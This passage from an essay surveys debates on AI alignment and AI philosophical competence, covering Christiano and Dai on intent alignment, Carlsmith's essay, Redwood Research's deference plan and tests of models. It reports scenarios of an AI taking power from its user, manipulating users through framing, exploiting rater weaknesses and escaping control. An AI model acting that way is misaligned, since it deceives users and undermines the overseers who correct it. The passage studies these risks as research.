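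The contrast is clear at the extremes, but Dai pointed out that some errors must be so severe that nobody would still describe the AI as trying to do what its user wants. He suggested calling an AI X% aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano replied that this doesn't measure how the AI behaves with the computing power it actually has, though he had no formal definition to replace it.

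Even a perfectly aligned AI might not leave the philosophy to people. If an AI were given an indirect definition of "my long-term values", as in Christiano's 2012 proposal, and pursued those values effectively, Christiano says it would probably take power away from its user in the short term to expand faster and keep the user safer. He calls such an AI aligned but not corrigible, and suspects that corrigibility implies alignment but not the reverse. So his reply to Dai depends on corrigibility, which he admits he can't define precisely either.

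### Keeping deliberation apart from competition

In 2021 Christiano described a larger purpose for this division of labour, which he called decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes thinking about what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements, while competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He worries that competition pushes people to adopt whichever ideas spread best and to delegate to whichever AI is available first. He also expects competition to speed up as AI systems take part.

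Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want, but they would have to stop most economic development as well as fighting, because growth could also give one of them an advantage later. Christiano's alternative is for each of them to have an AI that earns money, defends them and gathers influence for them. Once Alice knows what she wants, she tells her AI how to use the influence. If both AIs are competent enough to shield their users, the conclusions Alice and Bob reach should depend very little on how the competition is going.

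Philosophy could then go on at a human pace. Christiano most trusts the familiar kind of moral change, in which people talk, gradually refine their norms and raise new generations. He doesn't think being able to make people much cleverer is a reason to do it quickly. He also thinks waiting loses little. In reply to a question about settling space, he estimated that each year of delay loses roughly a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, ten thousand years of argument about whether Z is better than A would lose one part in 100,000.

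But he was much less sure that people would have this long. In the same discussion he said he had been imagining ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but that even this might not be realistic.

### Seven mistakes by a well-meaning AI

After a conversation with Dai, Christiano wrote a list of seven errors that an AI might make while trying to do what its user wants. He asked Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), "Would you call these failures of alignment?" The table also shows what would probably happen if the AI followed a simple rule of asking before doing anything irreversible.

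| The mistake | Effect of asking first |
|---|---|
| The AI misses a chance of acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate but can predict each other. The chance disappears once the AI becomes too powerful. | Little, unless the AI knows that the chance exists |
| It avoids a "values handshake", an agreement with a rival to pursue compromise values, and loses out to competitors as a result. | Little, because the mistake is too much caution |
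| Under competitive pressure it makes a binding handshake that people would later recognise as a poor one. | The AI asks |
| It overlooks a surprising argument that people ought to develop as fast as possible, and half the value of the universe is lost. | Little, because asking takes time |
| Unsure what consciousness is and under pressure from competitors, it runs simulations that contain a catastrophic amount of suffering. | The AI asks, if it treats past suffering as irreversible |
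| In fighting for its user's values, it accepts a risk of extinction that the user would reject on reflection. | The AI asks |
| It gives in to someone who credibly threatens to blow up the world, when it should have refused. | The AI asks, if the threat leaves time |

Christiano wouldn't call any of these a failure of alignment. He argues that people will face the same problems whether or not they build AI, and that the techniques for solving them probably have little to do with building an AI "that won't kill us outright". An AI may well solve many of them eventually, but that doesn't make them alignment problems. He also expects an AI to prove the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which isn't an alignment problem either. But if an AI took control of the world from people and then could never resolve such questions, he would probably call that a failure of alignment.

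A participant called zhukeepa had classed all seven as alignment failures. He feared that a well-intentioned assistant that didn't understand people well would do such things, and he wanted the AI to consult its user before doing any of them. Christiano answered that knowing when to consult mostly takes simple arguments about what is irreversible and what uses a lot of resources. He said an AI could notice that a permanent agreement is a big deal without the incredible sophistication it might need to work out which binding agreements are good. He thought the same was true of the rest of the list, except possibly acausal trade, which he considered more of a gradual problem than a catastrophe.

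This is convincing for the binding handshake, the simulations and the risk of extinction. It works less well for the avoided handshake and the slow development, where an AI that waits for permission may make the mistake it is trying to avoid. The AI could also treat waiting as an irreversible choice and ask about it. But every day of waiting closes off some option, so the AI would need to judge which lost options matter, and that takes more than a simple rule.

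### The argument about the word

Part of this dispute is only about what "alignment" should mean. Christiano had used Nick Bostrom's term "control problem", but he switched to "alignment" after Bensinger started an email discussion among about a dozen people and suggested treating the two terms as synonyms. Dai objected that many readers had learned the word from MIRI, which used it for a much larger set of problems, so they would expect Christiano's approach to alignment to solve far more than he intended. Dai thought Christiano should pick another term or add a disclaimer everywhere.

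Bensinger's definition fell between the two. He wanted an AI that people could use for at least some ambitious things without inadvertently causing anything the operator would consider terrible. He thought that if the developers got alignment right, a moral error on their part shouldn't automatically lead to a catastrophe. On this definition, several of Christiano's seven mistakes might count as alignment failures, because a system that fails gracefully would not make them.

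Christiano was willing to explain his usage more often but preferred to keep the narrow meaning. That meaning now has its own name, intent alignment, which he uses in an interview with Filan (2021). A separate name removes much of the confusion Dai complained about, but it doesn't make the seven mistakes any less likely, as zhukeepa recognised when he restated his objection without the disputed word. He argued that an AI could be corrigible and still unsafe if it didn't know which of its actions were important enough to check.

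### Knowing when to ask

Dai replied that a system needs philosophical competence just to notice when it should admit ignorance, which raises a similar problem. If the system lacks that competence, the user needs enough of it to notice the mistake and overrule the system. Dai couldn't see how an AI that improvises its picture of human values would recognize its limits, since it has no theory of how good the picture is.

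Christiano agreed that recognising one's own errors may be hard, but he saw no reason to predict a simple, systematic error such as overconfidence. He argued that an AI that behaves reasonably in everyday work must already be avoiding catastrophic overconfidence, so its later behaviour isn't a separate worry.

zhukeepa tried to make the requirement more exact. Suppose a user would regard certain actions as high-impact. The AI is well calibrated if it correctly classifies each of these as high-impact with a probability of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. With an ε of one in a thousand and a thousand independent high-impact decisions, the chance that the AI recognises them all is only

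0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

But an action that the AI fails to flag usually turns out fine, or people can repair the damage. Let f be the fraction of unflagged actions that end in catastrophe. For N decisions, the expected number of catastrophes is

N × ε × f

If f is 0.01, the thousand decisions carry about a 1% risk of at least one catastrophe, compared with about 39% if f is 0.5. The two sides can agree on the definition of alignment and still disagree widely about these numbers.

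zhukeepa expected both ε and f to be uncomfortably high for an AI that thinks differently from its user. He described a very awkward friend who took slips of paper with clever replies on a date and read from them when he ran out of things to say. It is easy to persuade such a friend to leave the slips at home. It is much harder to explain what was wrong with them in a way that also prevents his next mistake, which may look completely different. zhukeepa thought an AI's user would have the same difficulty, with higher stakes, because so much of what people know about each other is tacit.

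Christiano accepted that people have a great deal of such knowledge but denied that an AI must share it to be safe. He thought an AI could generalise differently from a person and still avoid actively working against them. He regarded subtle, well-meant catastrophic errors as "quite rare", and a much smaller problem than AI systems that aren't trying to help at all. The accidental catastrophes he could think of were mostly things like starting a nuclear war by mistake, and making the AI think more like a human wouldn't protect especially well against those. He asked zhukeepa what large class of subtle errors he was missing.

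He also thought his critics were imagining an AI that was brilliant in some ways and implausibly stupid in others. He said that even existing machine learning was better than the AI in their examples at predicting which actions a human would consider potentially catastrophic. Dai asked which existing system he meant, and whether anyone had built it. Dai added that because amplification combines a tree of short messages with a trained model, a weakness in either is enough to make the whole system stupid in some area.

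Christiano's position in the 2018 exchange has held up fairly well. Today's language models can readily list what people would find alarming about a proposed plan, which is some evidence for a low ε on familiar dangers. However, a model that identifies these dangers when asked may not check for them unprompted in the middle of a long task.

Asking the user does not correct moral errors that the user shares. zhukeepa noted that people's own ideas of what is high-impact are often wrong. An assistant built in a society that accepted slavery could have predicted perfectly which actions slave owners would consider catastrophic, and buying another slave would not have been among them. It would have had no reason to ask, and if it had asked, the owner would have told it to go ahead. Christiano could fairly reply that the society would have done no better without the assistant. He left such errors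 out of his research partly because a well-motivated human assistant would make them too.

### Decisions that come too soon

Handing a question back to people helps only if they have time to answer it. Three of Christiano's seven mistakes involve competitive pressure, and the threat to blow up the world could come with a deadline. Suppose Alice hasn't yet decided whether Z is better than A. Bob's AI offers a permanent agreement about who may settle which territory and how many people may live there, and the offer expires on Friday. Alice's AI correctly identifies the decision as irreversible and asks her. She doesn't know, but she has to either accept the offer or let it expire, and either choice in effect answers the question.

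A commenter on Christiano's 2021 plan made a more general version of this point. In a sufficiently strange situation, the user's intentions may not be well defined, because the user has never thought about anything like it. The AI then has to ask the user to deliberate so that it can go on competing, although the plan was meant to keep deliberation separate from competition. Competition also tends to create strange situations, since each side tries to surprise the other.

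Dai had earlier given a reason to expect philosophy to fall behind. He wrote that several approaches to alignment mainly speed up intellectual progress that resembles fairly easy classes of problem in complexity theory, such as those where a judge can check a proposed solution quickly. If philosophical progress belongs to a much harder class, or if nobody knows how to state it as such a problem, aligned AI will speed up everything else first. He thought such an AI could take the world in a worse direction than having no AI would, but would still be much better than an unaligned one.

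Christiano's best guess is that people would make agreements early and quickly, through their AIs, so that nobody suffers badly for thinking slowly. These agreements could be minimal. Alice and Bob might promise not to find out who has won the competition until they have reached a fuller bargain. Or they might promise to divide resources much later, based on a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing the result. He admits that these ideas are "pretty weird" and that he has no real story about how to solve the problem.

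Such agreements help because Alice and Bob only have to settle how they will decide later, which is easier than settling population ethics now. But choosing how to decide is still partly philosophical, because different ways of deliberating could lead them to different conclusions. An early agreement might exclude a way they would have preferred after more thought.

### Whether people stay fit to decide

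The reply also assumes that the people who receive the hard questions can handle them. In amplification, Christiano distinguishes the overseer, who helps train the system, from the end user. He usually imagines the overseer as someone like an engineer at Google, while the end user is more like a member of the public who visits Google's website. During training, the overseer asks what the agent should do to be corrigible to a particular customer, and the system learns to answer.

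The customer has less control than the word "corrigible" suggests. Dai pointed out that the AI presumably wouldn't give her its source code or help her rob a bank, and that Google wouldn't let her modify it or shut it down. He thought "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" was more accurate. So the customer may make the final decision about what she values, while the company decides which of her conclusions the assistant will act on.

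Developers can choose their overseers, train them and keep them in familiar conditions, but they can't do this for users. When another researcher hoped that training overseers might solve the problem of unreliable human judgement, Christiano replied that overseers can't take the place of the people whose wishes the system is supposed to serve. If those people reason badly, a perfectly corrigible assistant will still help them act on their conclusions.

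The assistant might also make people reason worse. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai begins with the well-known fact that machine learning systems often fail on inputs designed to fool them and in situations unlike their training. He sees no reason to think that human values are free of the same weaknesses, and even an aligned AI could expose them by accident. For example, an assistant trying to find out what its user likes might unintentionally search for a flaw in her judgement by trying thousands of options and settling on one that gets an enthusiastic reaction because of some quirk of hers.

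When Dai raised these worries in another discussion, a commenter replied that he trusted gut feelings more than reflection, because a grand theory may call for killing a whole class of people when instinct says that killing so many is wrong. Dai answered with a case in which instinct gives little guidance. A game on a very powerful computer has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Dai asked whether it is all right to shut the game down, and whether it matters if the player saves it first but never intends to resume it, or if identical copies of the creatures are living in other copies of the game. Leaving the game on forever isn't a safe default, because if shutting it down is fine, running it wastes resources that could do more good elsewhere. Dai later suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other.

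An assistant that leaves a philosophical question to its user has done everything Christiano asks of it. But neither her instincts nor any settled theory has prepared her to answer the question. She will probably ask the assistant for arguments, and how it selects and presents them may decide her answer.

Other people's assistants may be worse, because some will try to persuade her on purpose. Christiano admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly into his plan. People need to hear each other's arguments to deliberate well, but each also has a motive to filter information, mislead and exploit fears. He doesn't think intent alignment solves this and isn't sure that anything solves it cleanly. Alice and Bob could think separately for a very long time before talking again, but then they would learn nothing from each other. They could also agree to avoid certain kinds of manipulation. Dai replied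 that a sane civilisation would already have many people studying how to define manipulation and enforce such agreements, and that almost nobody was studying this. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page, which collects posts on the subject, is still a stub, and Dai wrote the first four posts it lists.

### How much people would lose by themselves

One benefit of competition is that people who reason very badly tend to lose money, influence or wars, and less foolish people take over. If everyone's AI assistant protects their position, this benefit disappears, and a community with terrible habits of thought can keep its share of the future indefinitely. Christiano raised this problem and found it a bit scary, but on balance he still favoured decoupling deliberation from competition, perhaps while keeping some safe forms of competition, such as countries competing to be good places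 to live.

Dai thought the problem might be much deeper. He suggested that human deliberation may have got as far as it did only because of competition, and that perhaps hardly anyone knows how to do it well without that pressure. He also suggested that beliefs, like clothes, serve partly as signals to other people, so standards of reasoning may drift as randomly as fashions do. In the past, groups that happened to have good standards spread them by conquest or by example. He didn't know what would correct the drift without competition.

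Dai and Christiano put rough numbers on this disagreement. Dai expected people to lose well over 50% of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate correctly. Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the easy losses but would do little about the hard ones. He saw little empirical support for widespread, permanent backsliding. Dai said he wasn't claiming direct evidence of permanence, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future, but he already saw severe backsliding in public debate.

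Christiano's estimate that subtle catastrophic errors are rare was about mistakes by a well-meaning AI, while the 20% is about mistakes by the people it serves. By his own numbers, then, leaving the philosophy to people is far from safe. He rated the value lost to bad deliberation as about as important as AI alignment, with perhaps ten to a hundred times less investment in preventing it, though he was more optimistic than Dai and would give it lower priority.

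Neither man had much evidence for his numbers. Many societies have recovered from bad ideas, but hardly any have been rich, safe from their rivals and able to make their beliefs permanent. Christiano thought the main source of the easy losses was that people might use AI to lock in a poor view before they could change their minds. He was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment even if people wanted to make them. This would probably protect deliberation, but somebody would have to decide which commitments to forbid while the philosophical questions behind them were still open.

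## Language models trained to do philosophy

An assistant asked for arguments about population ethics has to choose which ones to give and how to put them, and doing that well takes philosophical skill. Language models already do this. They get whatever skill they have from a vast amount of human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, so nobody has to divide a moral question into short tasks first. A model can read all of Huemer's paper, and the objections to it, before it discusses whether Z is better than A.

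This removes much of the first half of Dai's dilemma. He worried that short messages would destroy a translator's feel for whole sentences, but a model that learns from whole sentences can acquire something like that feel, and perhaps a similar one for moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, expects AI systems to pick up many human intuitions from human data. He points out that current models already classify pointless intense pain as bad.

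However, nobody has specified the method such a model uses. An amplified system keeps a record of who answered which question, but a trained model's skill lies in billions of numbers that no one can read directly. Its training text also consists mostly of finished arguments, which show little of how past arguments change the way a person judges new ones. Dai thought nobody could observe that part of philosophy. Although one answer from a model is short, developers want models to work for months without supervision, which would make the deliberation open-ended again.

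### Extending human concepts to new cases

On 29 January 2026, Joe Carlsmith published an essay about what such models would need. He works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, compares philosophy with a standard problem in machine learning, where a system that learned from one range of cases has to deal with cases outside it. People have the same problem with their concepts. They learn to use the word "knowledge" in ordinary situations, and then Gettier describes a strange one and they have to decide whether the word still applies. Carlsmith's argument is roughly this:

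1. AI systems will have to apply concepts such as honesty to situations unlike any that people have faced, and sometimes they won't be able to ask anyone.
2. Extending a concept to such a situation is philosophical work.
3. Some concepts may have no objectively correct extension, but people would still care which one the AI chose, and they can't fully describe how they would want it to choose.
4. For a few concepts, a wrong extension could do permanent damage.
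5. So AI systems need the ability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and also the disposition to do that kind and no other.

His example for the third premise is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. Two people with the same values could refine them differently and reach opposite verdicts, and there may be no fact about who refined them correctly. In that case, teaching a model philosophy is more like raising it in a particular culture than like teaching it physics.

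Carlsmith expects the ability to reason about ethics as humans would to arrive eventually without special effort, because a superintelligent system would know better than people do how people extend their ethics. He worries more about whether a system will be disposed to reason that way, since it can know how humans would reason and still reason differently.

He is particularly worried about manipulation. People have only a rough idea of what counts as manipulative. Brainwashing obviously does, but emotional rhetoric may or may not. An advanced AI will predict people's reactions much better than parents can predict their children's or advertisers their customers', so it will constantly meet cases that human practice doesn't cover. Some will be too complicated to explain to people, and others will leave no time to ask them. Even when the AI can ask, it may be able to tell that a user will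 approve of a plan if it is described one way and object if it is described another. The AI then chooses the user's answer by choosing the description, so a rule of asking before doing anything irreversible doesn't help.

Carlsmith also thinks some people exaggerate how much philosophy is needed to make AI safe. An AI needs no sophisticated theory to recognise that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Its concept of honesty only has to hold up under the pressure the system actually puts on it. People also get philosophical questions wrong all the time without ruining the future. He sees no need to solve consciousness or decision theory now, or even to be confident about the procedure for solving them.

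He adds that unusual cases often matter less. Someone who values life might wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the features that make this unclear probably also make the pattern matter less to that person. This is plausible for the pattern but not for Z, which is unusual because it contains so many people, and a mistake about Z would matter more as the population grows.

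Carlsmith would have developers first build AI systems that don't turn against people, then use them for work that doesn't need very human-like judgement, and then get their help with the harder philosophy. He admits that developers can't leave the problem of manipulation until later, because the systems helping with the research would already be able to manipulate the researchers.

### Grading philosophical work

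To train the right disposition, developers have to tell good philosophy from bad. Carlsmith compares this with other work that is hard to check. Developers can't yet grade a system's forecasts about the distant future, but they can grade its short-term forecasts or its forecasts of events that have already happened. They can test arguments about safety on systems where a mistake would do little harm. Ethics has no such substitute, because historians can record where moral opinion settled, but that doesn't show the opinion is true.

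Most of his suggestions for making progress are familiar. Developers could collect examples of excellent philosophical reasoning, preferably from people facing a real decision, since academic papers tend to deal with broader theory. They could also train related skills such as legal analysis and forecasting, have experts rate the results, and watch what models conclude when given a chance to reflect. To judge work beyond the experts' own level, he would use scalable oversight, a family of methods that includes amplification and debate. The old problem then returns at the grading stage, because judges who rely on amplification have to check philosophy in pieces, even if the model learned it whole.

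Dai answered Carlsmith in a comment the next day. He listed five difficulties and called them closely related. As an argument, they come to this:

1. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, has no trustworthy standard behind it, and may stay that way with any foreseeable method.
2. Human ratings aren't safe once a system with superhuman abilities optimises for them.
3. Scalable oversight has produced underwhelming results so far and seems to face special difficulties in philosophy.
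4. A model may look competent without having learned every important part of how people do philosophy.
5. People disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong, so resembling it is no guarantee of quality.
6. AI could therefore overtake people in most areas while its philosophy lags behind or is distorted, and by then it would probably be too late to stop.

A small calculation shows why the second difficulty gets worse as training improves. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's arguments is bad but so persuasive that raters prefer it to any good one. If training selects the best of ten arguments, it selects a bad one about 1% of the time. If it effectively selects the best of 5,000, the probability is

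1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.99

The model now normally produces arguments that exploit what was a rare weakness in the raters. Nobody knows how common such arguments are overall, and philosophers would disagree about which ones count. Some would include Parfit's argument for Z, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living.

Dai sees two possible responses to the fifth difficulty. Developers could impose their own philosophical tradition on everyone else, or they could try to have AI reproduce the whole range of human philosophies. He finds neither acceptable and sees no better compromise between them. Carlsmith acknowledges that people may differ in how they reflect as well as in what they value, but he treats this as part of the general question of whom an AI should be aligned with, which he leaves open.

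The disagreement extends to philosophical method. Carlsmith says philosophers typically look for reflective equilibrium. Another commenter warned that building this into the definition of human-like philosophy could be a philosophical mistake, and recommended critiques by Peter Singer, Jeff McMahan and others. A developer who hires philosophers to write training examples takes a side in that dispute, perhaps without knowing it.

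Dai later discussed some of these issues with Fin Moorhouse on a Forethought podcast, including whether a good future requires philosophers to converge or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Institutions already let people with incompatible beliefs live side by side, and relying on them would spare developers from choosing a single philosophy. This approach works less well for decisions that bind everyone, such as how many people may settle a distant planet. They also discussed what Dai calls illegible problems, which are extremely important but which almost no one has noticed. Training by feedback is poorly suited to these problems, because raters are unlikely to reward a model for raising something they don't recognise as a problem.

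In a follow-up to his comment, Dai described a narrow way out, in which the AI systems realise that they are bad at philosophy, understand what this means for the rest of AI development, and so help bring about a pause. He thought they would probably lack this kind of strategic judgement too, but that developers might find that flaw somewhat easier to fix than philosophical incompetence.

### Decades of work without supervision

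Carlsmith wants people to stay involved for as long as possible. In February 2026, the AI safety group Redwood Research considered what to do when they no longer can. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is mainly about deferring in a hurry, which it says carries huge risks and is much worse than having more time. Its central argument goes like this:

1. As AI improves, developers who insist on making every decision themselves will fall behind, and eventually nobody will be able to control a system that wants to escape control.
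2. Developers may be able to build a first set of systems that aren't secretly working against them and whose judgement matches that of top human experts.
3. Those systems would work on making their successors wiser and better aligned as well as more capable.
4. If they did this well enough, each generation would leave the next in a better position to continue.
5. So the systems to which people first hand over don't have to be perfect.

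Redwood Research calls the range of good-enough starting points a "Basin of Good Deference". The idea extends Christiano's basin of corrigibility by also requiring the systems to be wise enough to avoid terrible decisions. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but is unsure how it works or how easy it is to enter. It guesses that systems given a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month, over other dangers.

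In this plan, people keep control of the largest questions of value, including how to govern Earth in the long run and what to do with the rest of the universe, as they might in bounded task delegation. But the systems would also decide on overall strategy, which Redwood describes as crucial and extremely hard to check. For instance, they would have to decide whether to accept a greater risk of disaster now in exchange for a smaller risk later. That decision is hard to make without some view about how much future people count, which is a question in population ethics.

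The work could also be very long. Redwood says the systems must stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human labour, and suggests that they might run more than thirty times as fast as people. At thirty times human speed, a decade of thought takes four months. Redwood guesses that most of the difficulty is in building systems that can safely match top experts for a reasonable period, such as a month. Getting from there to a decade should be easier, because the systems can make themselves reliable for longer periods.

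That may be true of technical skill, where a system that can fix its errors for a month will often be able to go on fixing them. Values can change too slowly for a month's test to reveal much. If each month of thought replaces 1% of a system's remaining original commitments, an observer would probably see nothing unusual in the first month, but after ten years

1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 0.70

of them would be gone. Some of those changes might be improvements, and the observer would need a philosophical standard to say which. Redwood does require the systems to withstand "memetic drift", in which ideas that spread through a population of AIs change what they do. It also concedes that it may be hard to tell when the systems are good enough, so they may not know how much effort to spend on improving themselves.

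Redwood guesses that the judgement of top experts is sufficient even when those experts disagree strongly, partly because new evidence can clarify many disputes and there would be enough labour to follow several strategies at once. Experiments can show which of two training methods works better, but not which of Parfit's premises the systems should give up.

### Whether philosophy is a science like any other

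All these plans would be safer if skill at science brought philosophical skill with it. The online essay *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, published in April 2026, explains why it might. Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is a science. It isn't a natural science like chemistry, but neither is mathematics. He thinks an epistemologist studies knowledge itself, and not the word "knowledge", just as an ornithologist studies birds. To defend this view, he usually takes some supposed difference between philosophy and the sciences and argues that it misdescribes one of them or doesn't amount to much. The essay draws a conclusion for AI:

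1. The methods of philosophy are not starkly different from those of other sciences.
2. Philosophical progress comes from thousands of researchers making small contributions, so many copies of an AI could work on different problems at once.
3. An AI that can automate the natural and formal sciences can carry out their methods.
4. So if developers can automate those sciences, they can automate philosophy too.

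The second premise seems to contradict the first step of Dai's dilemma, that philosophical questions don't divide into small pieces. But the contributions Williamson has in mind come from people who have read widely and may spend years on a problem. Even if he is right, philosophy might divide into projects the size of a doctoral thesis but not into fifteen-minute tasks.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* tentatively sides with Dai, although the same writer had leaned towards Williamson six months earlier. Dai finds it suspicious that the same AI methods should happen to work equally well for science and philosophy when people understand the nature of science so much better. He points out that mathematics has formal logic and set theory, and that science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from data. This rule considers every computer program that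 could have produced the data so far and gives a program of L bits a weight of

2^(−L)

A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore gets 1,024 times the weight. Nobody could run the full calculation, but it defines exactly how much weight a simpler hypothesis should get. Philosophy has no accepted rule of this kind, so Beisbart and colleagues had to choose the weights in their model of reflective equilibrium themselves.

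A defender of Williamson could reply that scientists made excellent progress for centuries before Solomonoff proposed his rule in the 1960s. Philosophers may just not have found a formal theory of philosophy yet. This is a fair answer to the claim that philosophy must have a method of its own, but it doesn't explain why developers should expect AI to learn philosophy as quickly as it learns mathematics.

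Some of the dispute may come from how people use the word "philosophy". Several commenters, like Dai, use it for questions that still lack an established method, which makes philosophy exceptional by definition. But settling the definition wouldn't help an AI that has to answer one of those questions now.

Another commenter said the difference is that physicists and mathematicians define their terms and then take the definitions for granted, whereas philosophers have to use categories while asking whether those categories are any good. Someone else replied that every science relies on words and that poor concepts can mislead scientists in any field, so the difference might only be one of degree.

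A third commenter thought philosophers simply get stuck in wrong answers more easily, and offered Newcomb's problem as an example. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would also take a second box containing $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are:

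- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The commenter had met someone who accepted that people who take one box end up richer but still recommended taking both. Others replied that this person hadn't overlooked anything, because that fact is practically part of the problem statement. Some people who take both boxes think a perfectly predictable choice isn't free. They reason that, to whatever extent they are free, the contents of the closed box are already settled, so they may as well take the extra $1,000. So even when a puzzle measures outcomes in dollars, philosophers disagree about whether ending up with more money shows that someone chose well.

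For training an AI, whether feedback is available probably matters more than whether philosophy counts as a science. Mathematicians, like philosophers, work mainly by thinking, but a computer can check a formal proof. An AI that rejected quantum mechanics would soon make wrong predictions, whereas one with a mistaken ethical view about future generations could build machines that carried it out very well, and nothing the machines did would reveal the mistake.

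### Learning from the questions that people can check

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful than Dai. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they fell short, he thinks they would probably come closer than humans. In an earlier piece for Forethought, he recommended handing most high-stakes decisions to philosophically reflective AIs whose values change as they consider moral arguments. This is nearly pure open-ended value delegation, so it depends heavily on whether anyone can train such systems well.

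One of his proposals is an escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade the first models on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach. The improved models then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they could write. Many readers can tell that Parfit is very good without being able to match him. Judging isn't always easier than producing, though. In chess, for example, establishing that a move is the best one is generally no easier than finding it.

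Bentham's Bulldog also acknowledges that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. He suggests training several different models and trusting them where they converge. But the models might agree only because they all learned from much the same books. On a Forethought podcast, Moorhouse doubted that systems could repeatedly evaluate themselves as well as the plan needs. The discussion also covered the danger that people would reject any moral conclusion they found weird and so lock in something mediocre. The Repugnant Conclusion would be an obvious candidate for rejection, whether or not it is true.

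The second proposal comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, and Bentham's Bulldog considers it arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", meaning general policies for forming beliefs. One system might give a lot of weight to intuitions, for example, and another to the simplicity of theories. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then ask the one that did best the questions whose answers can't be checked.

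If Williamson is right, this plan is sensible, because reasoning that works in one science should be useful in another. But checkable questions can't always distinguish between constitutions. Suppose two constitutions give identical instructions for mathematics, physics and forecasting, but in ethics the first instructs the system to take its reaction to a particular case seriously, and the second instructs it to trust general principles instead. The two systems would get the same score on every checkable question and could still disagree about Z. Developers who preferred the simpler constitution would be making a philosophical choice that the test scores didn't settle.

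Bentham's Bulldog accepts that success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He hopes that a superintelligence would have better ones, because it wouldn't share human biases such as the inability to picture large numbers. Being able to picture large numbers would settle the question about Z only if Huemer is right that people dislike Z because they can't.

### What tests of models can measure

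Researchers have only begun to study how well current models do philosophy. Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, remarked that more people were visibly working on getting AI to draw hands than on improving its philosophical reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog judges from experience that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates and somewhat worse than doctoral students. This is one reader's impression of how good the answers look to a human, the kind of evidence Dai distrusts.

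In a more systematic test, David Freeborn, a professor at the London campus of Northeastern University, gave a variety of models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which had asked a large group of professional philosophers for their positions on major questions. Such a test can show whether the models' answers tend to match those of the profession, but not whether they are right, because the survey has no answer key.

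Even agreement is harder to define than it sounds. Suppose 60% of philosophers accept some view and 40% reject it. A model that always accepts the view will agree with a randomly chosen philosopher 60% of the time. A model that accepts it in 60% of conversations and rejects it in the rest reproduces the profession's opinions perfectly, but it agrees with a randomly chosen philosopher only

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

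of the time. The choice between these two ways of scoring is a small version of Dai's choice between imposing one tradition and reproducing them all. Either way, a model with a correct but unpopular view loses marks. A model that had doubted in 1900 that knowledge is justified true belief would have done badly.

Consistency tests avoid part of this problem. A researcher could ask a model in separate conversations for its credences in Addition, Equalising, Transitivity and the claim that Z is better than A, then check whether the four credences are consistent with each other. They could also describe the same act of persuasion in two ways and see whether the model calls it manipulative under one description and acceptable under the other. Either test could reveal poor reasoning, but a model whose views are consistent and wrong could pass both.

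Testing is much easier when the work can be scored. If an AI has to make a program run faster, anyone can time the program before and after, and developers can train the AI on the result. A defence of Z has no such score, and philosophers would probably disagree about an AI's defence much as they already do about Huemer's.
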